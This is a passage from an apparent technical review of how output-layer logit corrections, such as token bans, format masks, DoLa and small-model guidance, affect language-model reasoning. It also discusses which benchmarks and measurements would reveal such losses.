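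Answers also grew by about 40% on average with the top token banned, and the tuned OLMo and Gemma models wrote 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as usual with the top eight banned. The 512-token limit may have cut some of these answers short, but doubling it for Llama-3.1-8B made little difference to retention, which was 22% with one limit and 24% with the other.

### The position of the change matters as much as its size

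The same ban reduced every model's score to zero in every condition on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks scored by running the code, apart from one that still solved 1 of the 102 tasks it had solved before. Python has no synonym for "def" or "return", whereas English has several ways to say "therefore", so a correction that a model can work around by rephrasing its answer to a word problem may still prevent it from writing a working program.

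A control run on 100 GSM8K problems shows the same thing within a single task. Banning the top two tokens only in the middle of words reduced accuracy to between 1% and 5% in all four families. The tuned Gemma model scored 1% with this ban and 81% with a ban at word starts, even though the word-start ban was the larger intervention in bits. A model that can replace a whole word often cannot finish a partly written one in a different way. Any bias vector that covers the whole vocabulary carries this risk, because it acts on word fragments as well as whole words.

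Low MMLU scores under this method provide almost no evidence about reasoning. The answer to each question is a single letter, which counts as the start of a word, so the ban removes the model's chosen answer. Tuning made little difference on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where Llama-3.1-8B retained 53% before tuning and 45% after.

Two checks support the main GSM8K result. The gap between tuned and untuned models persisted at sampling temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Most runs used weights compressed to 4 bits, and repeating 50 of the conditions at 16 bits changed accuracy by at most 7 points in 47 of them, but in the worst case compression accounted for 18 points.

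### How much harsher is this than a real correction?

Taboo is far harsher than a typical correction because it bans the model's preferred word even when the model assigns it 99% probability, a preference that a moderate bias could not overturn. Its results therefore don't predict how much a mild bias would harm reasoning. But they show that tolerance varies greatly between models, so evidence that a tuned Gemma model keeps its reasoning is only weak evidence that a Llama model of similar size would.

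A text watermark is a useful comparison because it also alters the logits at every step. Suppose a watermark adds 2 to the logits of a random half of the vocabulary, redrawn each time. The runner-up can overtake the top token only if it receives the bonus and the top token does not, which happens at one step in four. Even then, the top token must be less than 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, the watermark cannot change the greedy choice, whereas Taboo always does.

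When the model samples, the same watermark changes a 60–40 choice between two tokens to about 92–8 if only the first gets the bonus, or 17–83 if only the second does. Averaged over all the random draws that assign the bonus, the first token's probability falls only from 60% to 57%, so the watermark adds a lot of noise but little consistent bias. The random picks that Yang and colleagues tested also added noise with little consistent bias, and they reduced accuracy only slightly, but they affected at most 64 steps per answer, while a watermark affects every step. These figures are a reason to expect modest harm from a watermark, but reasoning accuracy still has to be measured. The risk is greatest in code and formulas, where few tokens have acceptable replacements.

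Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested a ban list on four Qwen models with at most 4 billion parameters. They asked the models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then banned both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the models only had to express the same judgement in another word. However, the task involved no chain of reasoning.

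### Forced output formats

Format masks are the best-studied corrections in everyday use. Software that calls a language model often needs the reply in a structured format such as JSON or XML, and a format mask bans every token that would break that format.

The worry that masking logits to enforce a format harms reasoning goes back to Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024). *Let Me Speak Freely?* tested older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA-3-8B, and found that scores on reasoning tasks generally fell as format rules got stricter. Masking helped on some classification tasks, probably because it narrowed the range of answers.

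One of their most striking losses had a simple cause. In the Last Letter task, a model must join the last letters of several words. With JSON mode switched on, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every single reply. It had to commit to an answer before doing any of the work. GPT-4o mini did worse in JSON mode too, but recovered under a newer setting that enforces an exact schema:

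| GPT-4o mini | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Exact schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |

The strictest setting beat the looser JSON mode on all three tasks, so strictness alone cannot explain the harm. On GSM8K, asking for JSON reduced performance as much as enforcing it. Both results suggested that the prompt caused some of the loss.

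### Is it the mask or the prompt?

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of the mask. It gave each model the same format request with and without the mask, and compared both results with free-text answers. The tests covered four formats on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). For six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6.

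There was a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format tested. In 36 of those, the effect was already present with the request alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only with the mask.

Some losses were much larger than the 1.6-point average. On MATH-500 with JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points without the mask and 15.6 with it, averaged over several versions of the prompt. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it. The worst case was GPT-5.4 nano, a newer commercial model. On MATH-500 with XML, it lost 2.7 points without the mask and 59.4 with it. With the mask, its answers shrank to less than half their normal length, and it filled the answer field with placeholders saying it would solve the problem. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, coped well with the same XML mask, and GPT-5.4 nano itself had no trouble with a JSON mask. The authors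 suspect that its training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

That collapse matters for preservation claims in general, because a team that tested only JSON, or only the older model, would have concluded that the mask was harmless.

Some newer commercial models averaged higher scores with a JSON mask than in free text, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.6 points and Grok 4.1 Fast by 4.3. Open models' scores fell very little when the models could write hidden reasoning before the formatted reply.

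The drop in average accuracy understates how many individual answers changed. Of the answers that were correct in free text, 24.1% became wrong when a format request was added to the prompt, and 25.9% when the mask was also applied. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.3% and 55.7%, respectively. If the rates apply to the same pool of answers, the format request turned about 15 in every 100 answers from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right. Some of these flips would occur between any two differently worded prompts. The nearly equal rates suggest that the mask itself adds few flips on average.

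### Why a later study found gains

Nguyen and colleagues report a more favourable result. When they held the prompt and expected format fixed, accuracy with the mask consistently matched or exceeded accuracy without it across open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. They also cite an early rebuttal from the software company dottxt, which blamed the 2024 finding on unfair comparisons.

The two studies disagree mainly because they score badly formatted replies differently. Lee and colleagues try to recover an answer from them, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count them as wrong. Counting them as wrong gave Gemma-2-9B an accuracy of 0% on GSM8K without a mask, because only 0.2% of its JSON replies were readable. With the mask, it scored 86.7%. The model could already do the arithmetic, since it scored 82.9% when it could reason in plain text first and put only the answer in JSON.

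Gains were much smaller where the format was already reliable. Qwen3.5-4B produced readable JSON for 98.6% of GSM8K problems with or without the mask, and its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.6% with the mask. In this test, the mask also required the answer to be a whole number, which turned replies such as "28.00" into the expected "28".

The score that ignores formatting is the better measure of whether reasoning is preserved, and it shows a small average loss. The stricter score matters to deployers whose software rejects replies it can't parse.

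### When a mask provably cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a useful result about masks that act only on the final answer. Suppose the reasoning is already written and the mask allows the correct answer $Y^*$. Let $Z_t$ be the share of probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. Then the probability of the correct answer under the mask is

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

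Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the correct answer's probability can only stay the same or rise. If it was 40% and the mask removes 20% of the probability at one step, it becomes 0.4/0.8, or 50%. If greedy decoding already gives the correct answer, it still does with the mask, because each token of that answer was the top choice and remains so after the mask removes others.

On the Last Letter task, Llama-3-8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. A mask that enforced only the JSON layout left its accuracy at 53.6%, while one that also required exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. The model had often worked out the right letters but dropped one or added a space when copying them into the answer. The stricter mask corrected these copying errors without changing the reasoning that came before.

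The proof does not extend to a mask that acts on the reasoning. Such a mask may remove good lines of argument along with bad ones, and the authors say its effect is indeterminate in general. They tried one mild mask that forced every answer to open with "Let's think step by step". It usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems by 6.6 points.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports compatible results from tests of JSON prompts, JSON modes and function calls, in which a model fills in the inputs to a piece of software. Scores recovered whenever the model could reason freely before producing the structured reply. When it could not, scores fell a lot for models near the limit of their capacity but did not fall for models with capacity to spare.

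A simple remedy for format masks is to apply them only to the answer, not to the reasoning. Corrections for bias or hallucination cannot always be limited this way, because the wording they target can appear anywhere, including in the reasoning.

### Words like "wait"

Methods such as CALM make words like "wait" rarer to save tokens. Evidence from methods that make these words more likely shows how much their timing matters.

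*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo et al., 2026) describes a 2025 AIME problem that Qwen3-4B-Thinking normally fails to solve. At one step, the model assigns a high probability to "actually", then enumerates cases until it reaches its length limit. The paper's decoding method selects "wait" instead. The model then re-examines the problem, finds a pattern in the remainders after division by 25, and solves it. A penalty on "wait" would have made that path less likely. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the method.

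Forcing "Wait" into the text, however, does not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues tested a technique that replaces the model's stop signal with "Wait" to make it keep thinking. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the extra tokens did not improve accuracy further, and the model often restated the same conclusion. So the word helps when there is something to re-examine, but a constant penalty or bonus applies whether or not there is. Even if answers become shorter and the average score stays the same, the model may now fail on the problems that needed a second look.

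### Contrastive decoding: early gains

O'Brien and Lewis reported in 2023 that contrastive decoding improved performance on several reasoning benchmarks. Others have since applied it to different problems, including hallucination in image descriptions, and these uses raise separate questions about controls.

Later results on text were mixed. In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the original method on three sets of English mathematics problems. It raised LLaMA-2-13B's average score from 24.1% to 28.5%, but Baichuan-2-7B's only from 20.5% to 20.9%. Both are small models from 2023 that got most of the problems wrong with or without the method. Gains at that level may not carry over to a model that already solves nearly all such problems.

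### DoLa, which contrasts layers of one model

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", removes the need for a second model. Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make answers more factual. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and it is possible to read a rough next-token prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one. At each step DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, then scores each token by

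$$\ln p_{\text{final}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{early}}(v)$$

DoLa applies the usual plausibility constraint, based on the final layer. It reads internal activations but changes only the output scores, so it is an output-layer correction.

If the final layer gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the early layer gives them 50% and 10%, the ratios of final to early probability are 1.2 and 4. DoLa scales these ratios to sum to 1, which raises the second token's probability from 40% to 77%. The method is based on the idea that knowledge builds up through the layers, so a token that gains probability late is more likely to be correct.

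That assumption does not hold in every model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran DoLa on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and FACTOR, in which a model must pick the factually correct continuation of a text. They searched over ranges of layers and settings of the plausibility constraint, and reported the best result for each model. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option, accuracy changed as follows:

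| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 3 70B | 25–35% | no change |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

The original DoLa paper tested only Llama 1, the family with the largest gain here. It also left out a step when turning DoLa's scores into probabilities. On a version of TruthfulQA with several correct options, it reported that DoLa raised Llama 1 7B's score from 41% to 64%, but the corrected calculation gives 52% instead of 64%.

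Da Silva and colleagues offer an explanation based on the models they examined, in which correct and incorrect answers stay improbable through the early layers and then rise in probability at the same layer. Subtracting an early layer's logits therefore does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's score on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA from 30.8% to 35.1%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found no change for the same model. Sakai and colleagues followed the original paper's evaluation protocol, which may explain some of the difference. Both studies used multiple-choice tests of factual accuracy, so they show whether DoLa achieves its purpose but not whether it preserves reasoning.

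### What DoLa does to chains of reasoning

Zhu and colleagues provide direct evidence on reasoning for five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used MGSM, a set of school-level word problems translated into many languages, along with the three English sets:

| Model | Change on MGSM, average of 11 languages | Change on English mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | −4.5 | −6.5 |
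| Baichuan 2 7B | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | −0.5 | −3.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | +0.2 | +1.3 |

Averages hide larger shifts in individual languages. Mistral 7B changed by only 0.4 points overall, but it gained 4.8 points in Spanish and lost 3.2 in Bengali. DeepSeek 7B fell from 18.0% to 6.4% in Spanish, or from 45 solved problems to 16. Each language has 250 problems, so one problem is worth 0.4 points. The smaller shifts could easily be noise, but DeepSeek 7B's fall in Spanish is not.

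The paper attributes the trouble outside English to the early layers. When Mistral 7B solves problems in Chinese, only its last few layers predict Chinese tokens, so an early layer gives no useful comparison. This explanation cannot account for DeepSeek's losses in English.

He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, add a comparison that changes how the gains look. They tested DoLa with early and with late layers, and also tested the plausibility constraint on its own, with no contrast at all. These are the GSM8K scores:

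| Model | Ordinary decoding | Constraint alone | DoLa, early layers | DoLa, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7% | 81.6% | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.0% | 35.8% | 33.4% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 45.9% |

The constraint alone performs better than DoLa in every case. DoLa's apparent improvement over ordinary decoding in Mistral and Llama therefore comes from the constraint, and the contrast reduces that gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, the contrast with late layers lowered performance by 13.7 points relative to the constraint alone.

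For the same model and layers, DoLa raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 68.9% to 79.6%, but the share of informative answers fell from 92.4% to 75.0%. Testing only truthfulness would have missed both this drop and the loss in mathematics.

### DoLa on recent reasoning models

DoLa has very little effect on newer reasoning models. Tan and colleagues used it as a baseline on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 samples per problem. With DoLa, the average accuracy of a single attempt went from 78.2% to 77.8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 70.2% to 70.5% for MiMo-7B-RL, and from 83.7% to 84.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by less than half a percentage point for all three models. Answer length stayed about the same.

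This apparent preservation probably arises because the correction could rarely change which token was chosen. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the top token typically has more than 90% of the probability, and the top two together have more than 99%. When probability is this concentrated, the plausibility constraint often leaves only one token to choose from.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that changing these models' output scores can lower their accuracy. The paper's method mixes the final layer's probabilities with those of earlier layers, which makes the distribution flatter. Normally it switches to the mixture mostly where the model is unsure, and this selective version raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's single-attempt accuracy from 78.2% to 79.3%. Applying the mixture at every step of the thinking phase reduced accuracy to 64.6% and made answers a third longer than with the selective version.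 Removing the filter that limits the mixture to the final layer's top tokens caused most outputs to run until they hit the length limit.

With the same model and source of logits, the outcome ranged from a small gain to a 14-point loss, depending on where the rule acted. The near-zero effect of DoLa is therefore not proof that strong reasoning models tolerate logit corrections in general.

### Altered logits can also improve reasoning

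ThinkLogit is the method with which Zhang and colleagues used a small model's logits to improve the reasoning of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. Their small guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. They set the correction strength to 1 and averaged eight samples per problem. The overall gain of 7.5 points is made up of quite different results:

| Benchmark | Large model alone | Small guide alone | Large model with correction |
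|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6% | 16.2% | 22.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2% | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7% | 47.5% | 55.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.9% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3% | 36.2% | 54.1% |

On AIME 2025 the combination barely beats the small guide, so running the guide alone would have worked almost as well. But on the hardest MATH problems the combination beats both models by at least 7.8 points, and on the science and coding tests it improves on a large model that was already well ahead of its guide.

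The same guide also raised EXAONE-3.5-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 25.9 points, even though that model comes from a different family and tokenizes text differently. A guide trained by reinforcement learning improved R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which could already reason at length, from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025.

One variant of the method trains the guide further on mathematics problems to correct the large model's mistakes. Compared with the version without this training, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 58.5% on the hardest MATH problems but fell from 54.1% to 52.4% on LiveCodeBench. The variant still scored higher than the large model alone on both. The 1.7-point drop is small for a test of 200 coding problems, but a drop outside mathematics is consistent with fitting the correction to a single domain.

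### The measurements side by side

The experiments below used models of different ages and sizes. The contrastive decoding tests and most of the DoLa tests used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Those models often failed most of the problems before any correction, so correction could not lower their scores much. The Taboo and ThinkLogit experiments included models with 70 billion parameters or more, but from 2024 and early 2025. The format studies and the work of Tan and colleagues included newer models, mostly small ones. None of these experiments tested the largest current systems.

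| Intervention | Strength | Models | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at word starts (*Decoding-Level Taboo*) | Top token, every word | Four tuned models, 7–12B | School mathematics | 16–90% of solved problems retained |
| Same ban | Same | Same | Python code | Almost none retained |
| Format mask, same prompt (Lee and colleagues) | All invalid tokens | Six open models, 3–32B | Mathematics, science, logic | −1.6 points on average |
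| XML mask, same source | All invalid tokens | GPT-5.4 nano | Competition mathematics | −59.4 points, against −2.7 without the mask |
| Mask on the final answer only (Nguyen and colleagues) | All invalid answers | Nine open models, 1.7–9B | School mathematics | +2.0 to +27.8 points, partly from fewer unreadable replies |
| Contrast with a smaller model (Zhu and colleagues) | Full contrast | Two older models, 7B and 13B | English mathematics | +0.4 and +4.4 points |
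| DoLa, same source | Full contrast | Five older models, 7–13B | English mathematics | −6.5 to +1.3 points |
| DoLa, late layers (He and colleagues) | Full contrast | Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics | −10.8 points |
| DoLa (Tan and colleagues) | Full contrast | Three reasoning models, 4–30B | Mathematics, science, code | −0.4 to +0.4 points |
| Mixing in earlier layers, same source | Every thinking step | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Mathematics, science, code | −13.6 points |
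| ThinkLogit (Zhang and colleagues) | Correction strength 1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics, science, code | +7.5 points |

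## Which benchmarks would reveal a loss of reasoning?

A benchmark can reveal a loss of reasoning only if the correction changes tokens that the answers depend on and the model's confidence in those answers is low enough for the change to make them wrong. Many popular benchmarks do not meet both conditions, so an unchanged score on them is weak evidence that the correction preserved reasoning.

### What makes a test sensitive

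A correction has more chances to act in a long answer. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, report that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, generated 1,700 tokens per problem on GSM8K, 3,700 on MATH-500 and 13,100 on AIME. A correction that changed one token in 10,000, at random positions, would change at least one token in about 16% of the GSM8K answers and 73% of the AIME answers.

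The answer also has to depend on the earlier text. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the shortest stretch of reasoning after which the model can answer correctly. By this measure, some problems need no reasoning, because the model can answer them correctly without any. Such problems reveal little about reasoning, even when the model writes a long explanation. A developer can find them by cutting the base model's reasoning short and asking for the answer.

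Problems near the limit of a model's ability are the most sensitive to small losses. Item response theory, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses to rate models, explains why. In its simplest form, a model with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

If ability drops by 0.2, the success rate falls from 50% to 45% on a problem at the model's limit, but only from 95% to 94% on an easy problem and from 5% to 4% on a very hard one.

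*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared reasoning lengths. On questions that a model solved some of the time, accuracy dropped when the reasoning was much shorter or longer than usual. Length made little difference on easy questions or on those the model could not solve.

A developer can therefore run the base model several times on a large pool of problems and keep those it solves on, say, 20% to 80% of attempts. Both the base and the corrected model then need fresh runs on those problems. Some problems will have been selected only because the base model was lucky or unlucky on them, and its solve rate on these will tend to return to normal in later runs. If the first runs were reused as the baseline, that change would look like an effect of the correction.

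The formula models damage as a general drop in ability, but corrections don't always cause that kind of damage. Banning a necessary word can make a model fail an easy problem as surely as a hard one, so a few easy tests are still worth including.

### Evidence from quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. It disturbs the whole network, so it isn't an output-layer correction, but researchers have measured its effects on easy and hard problems much more thoroughly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, reduced the weights, activations and stored intermediate results of three R1-Distill-Qwen models to 4 bits. Accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

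| Test | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | −11.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| AIME, 120 problems | −20.0 | −8.3 | −4.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −20.9 | −5.2 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +1.5 | −7.1 | −6.1 |

Testing the 7B model only on GSM8K would have shown almost no loss, although the model lost nearly half of its correct AIME answers. The 32B model's AIME loss is only five problems, but the three mathematics tests rank in the same order for the 7B and 14B models, with gaps of different sizes. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found larger losses on harder mathematics and in smaller models.

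A benchmark can also be too hard to show a loss of reasoning clearly, because a model that starts with a low score has few points to lose. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the weights of the 1.5B model to 3 bits. Its score fell 20.7 points on GSM8K, from 84.2% to 63.5%, and 13.0 points on LiveCodeBench, from 17.5% to 4.5%. The drop on LiveCodeBench was smaller in points, but the model lost about three quarters of its correct programs there, compared with about a quarter of its correct answers on GSM8K. On GPQA-Diamond, its score fell from 30.8% to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

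The same paper tested a true output-layer correction, which subtracted a fixed penalty from the logits of 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction, such as "wait", "but" and "perhaps". Across five uncompressed models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, GSM8K scores changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, AIME scores changed by between −2.2 and +6.6 points, and GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.5 to 8.6 points. The paper reports the best of several penalty strengths for each model, so the gains are probably inflated. Some of the change on AIME is also noise, because one answer is worth 1.1 points. But on GSM8K alone, the penalty would have appeared to do almost nothing.

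### Why single-letter answers can mislead

Many multiple-choice evaluations don't have the model write out its reasoning. The software picks the answer letter with the highest logit directly after the question. If a fixed bias leaves the logits of the answer letters unchanged, or raises them all equally, their order and the score stay the same, however the bias affects ordinary text.

The opposite error occurs when a correction treats the answer letters differently. The token "A" can be an answer or an English article, and a penalty on it lowers the model's score on questions where A is correct and raises it on others. The low MMLU scores under the Taboo ban had a mechanical cause of this kind. Shuffling the options and reporting accuracy separately for each correct letter would expose the problem.

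Multiple-choice benchmarks are better at revealing a loss of reasoning when the model reasons before it answers. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, most of the uncompressed models wrote about 10,000 tokens per GPQA-Diamond question, so a correction could damage a lot of text before the model chooses a letter.

Tests that use one-token answers can miss changes that appear in free text. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, then tested the model on a large set of personality statements. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token barely changed, but in free text the edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. These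 edits changed the weights, but the same kind of test could miss the effects of an output-layer correction even more easily.

### How often does the correction act?

A correction that never changes a token on a benchmark cannot do harm there, so every preservation result should come with an activation rate. Under greedy decoding, this is the share of steps at which the correction changes the top token. Under sampling, a suitable measure is the total variation distance between the base probabilities $p_t$ and the corrected ones $p'_t$, averaged over steps:

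$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_t(v) - p'_t(v)|$$

This is the smallest possible chance that a draw from one distribution differs from a draw from the other. For the push of −0.5 in the toy vocabulary, it is 11.3%, even though greedy decoding still picks the same token.

The fairest way to measure the rate is to have the base model write the answers and compute the logits with and without the correction at every step, so that both sets share the same context. A fixed bias needs no second run, because the software can add it to the base model's existing logits.

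Reporting the share of answers with at least one changed token also helps. As with a gate, that share limits how far accuracy can move under greedy decoding. If a correction changes a token in 3 of 500 answers, accuracy can move by at most 0.6 points. The developer can then claim preservation on that kind of problem with confidence, but has learned nothing about how the model performs when the correction does change a token.

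An easier benchmark that contains the words a correction acts on may be a better test of that correction than a harder one that lacks them. A correction aimed at gender stereotypes may never act on an algebra problem, but it is much more likely to act on word problems about named people, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, or medical and legal cases. A correction aimed at hallucination should be tested on problems where the model has to recall a fact and then reason from it.

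Harm depends on which tokens change as well as how often they change. Lotfi and colleagues also penalized 50 mathematics and formatting tokens in the 1.5B model. Averaged over six compressed versions, accuracy fell by up to 9.5% and answers grew longer by up to 41%. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect, perhaps because random tokens from such a large vocabulary seldom come up. Sorting the changed tokens into ordinary words, numbers, code and answer labels would make such results easier to interpret.

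### Which tests still have headroom?

Older tests no longer suit the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several of these models score above 90% on MMLU, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the top models' scores were close together.

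Newer tests also saturate quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from 8.3% at its launch in January 2025 to 48.4% in February 2026 (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026). In January 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its main index (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, 2026). The firm's current methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, also classes GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests.

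In late November 2026 the leading models were roughly tied at 62 on the latest version of that index, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These are some of the tests in it:

| Test | Task | Number of tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 66 | 3 |
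| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 70 | 3 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 40 | 5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions, half of them on reasoning | 1,000 | 1 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about a long document | 100 | 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in office software | 657 | 1 |

Several of these benchmarks have too few tasks to detect a loss of one or two points. Headroom also depends on the model being tested. Most published corrections run on small open models, and an older benchmark may still be hard enough for those. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 77% on AIME and 62% on LiveCodeBench in the study by Lotfi and colleagues, but 96% on GSM8K.

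**Multi-step mathematics** can catch a model that loses track of an argument or stops checking its work, because one wrong intermediate result usually makes the final answer wrong. AIME problems still suit many small and medium-sized models. For stronger models, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* adds APEX 2025 and the mathematics questions from HLE-Gold to its AIME problems. The Artificial Analysis index no longer has a separate mathematics test, and its closest substitute is CritPt, which asks for formulas, numbers or short programs that are hard to guess.

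**Code** benchmarks can reveal whether a correction stops a model from producing the exact tokens a task requires. A correction that suppresses violent language might lower the logit of "kill", which is also the standard Unix command for stopping a program. The collapse on HumanEval under the Taboo ban was an extreme case of this problem. FrontierCode 2.0 is a good current test because a solution scores zero if it fails any blocking check, and one wrong token can cause that failure.

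**Science questions** can catch errors in combining recalled facts with calculation. They are especially relevant to corrections meant to reduce hallucination, which change how a model recalls facts. HLE-Diamond has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether a gain in one hides a loss in the other. CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science avoid the problem in GPQA-Diamond that a model can guess the right answer.

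**Instruction-following** benchmarks can reveal conflicts between the correction and the user's request. If the user asks for a certain word five times in a report, a penalty on that word may make the model fail even though its reasoning is sound. IFEval checks such requirements automatically, and Artificial Analysis now runs a separate test called IFBench. A model that solves problems well may still follow instructions poorly. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wants.

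**Long-context and agent tasks** can catch small errors that build up over many steps. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, and it often has to copy a file name, a customer's name or a command exactly. GDP.pdf gives credit only if the answer meets every requirement, and AutomationBench-AA gives none if the agent breaks a safety rule. GDPx, a set of 206 agent tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, leaves even more room for improvement. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in early November, reported a top score of just 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led the benchmark by late November. But 12% of 206 tasks is only about 25, so a correction that made the model fail one in ten of the tasks it had solved would lower its total by only two or three.

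**Tests in other languages** can reveal corrections that depend on English words. A list of English hesitation words may never affect a Chinese answer, while a penalty on a word fragment may damage unrelated Spanish words. Developers should report each language separately, because an average can hide a drop like DeepSeek 7B's in Spanish under DoLa. Global-MMLU-Lite, the multilingual test that Artificial Analysis lists, is multiple choice and has that format's weaknesses. MGSM is better for testing multi-step reasoning, but only in models that don't already solve nearly all of its problems.

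### What to measure beyond accuracy

Output length can change before accuracy does, and it determines much of the cost. In uncompressed models, the penalty on hesitation words shortened answers by 6% to 10% on average. Reversing the penalty to favour those words made the 1.5B model's answers up to 445% longer and cut accuracy by up to 34%. The median and the longest answers are worth reporting alongside the mean. If a model normally writes 5,000 tokens and a correction makes it repeat itself until it reaches a 32,768-token limit in 5% of answers, the mean rises by 28% but a typical answer is no longer than before.

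The developer should count answers that hit the token limit separately from those that reach a false conclusion, because an unfinished answer might be correct with a higher limit. The developer should use the same limit with and without the correction, then rerun the unfinished questions with a higher one.

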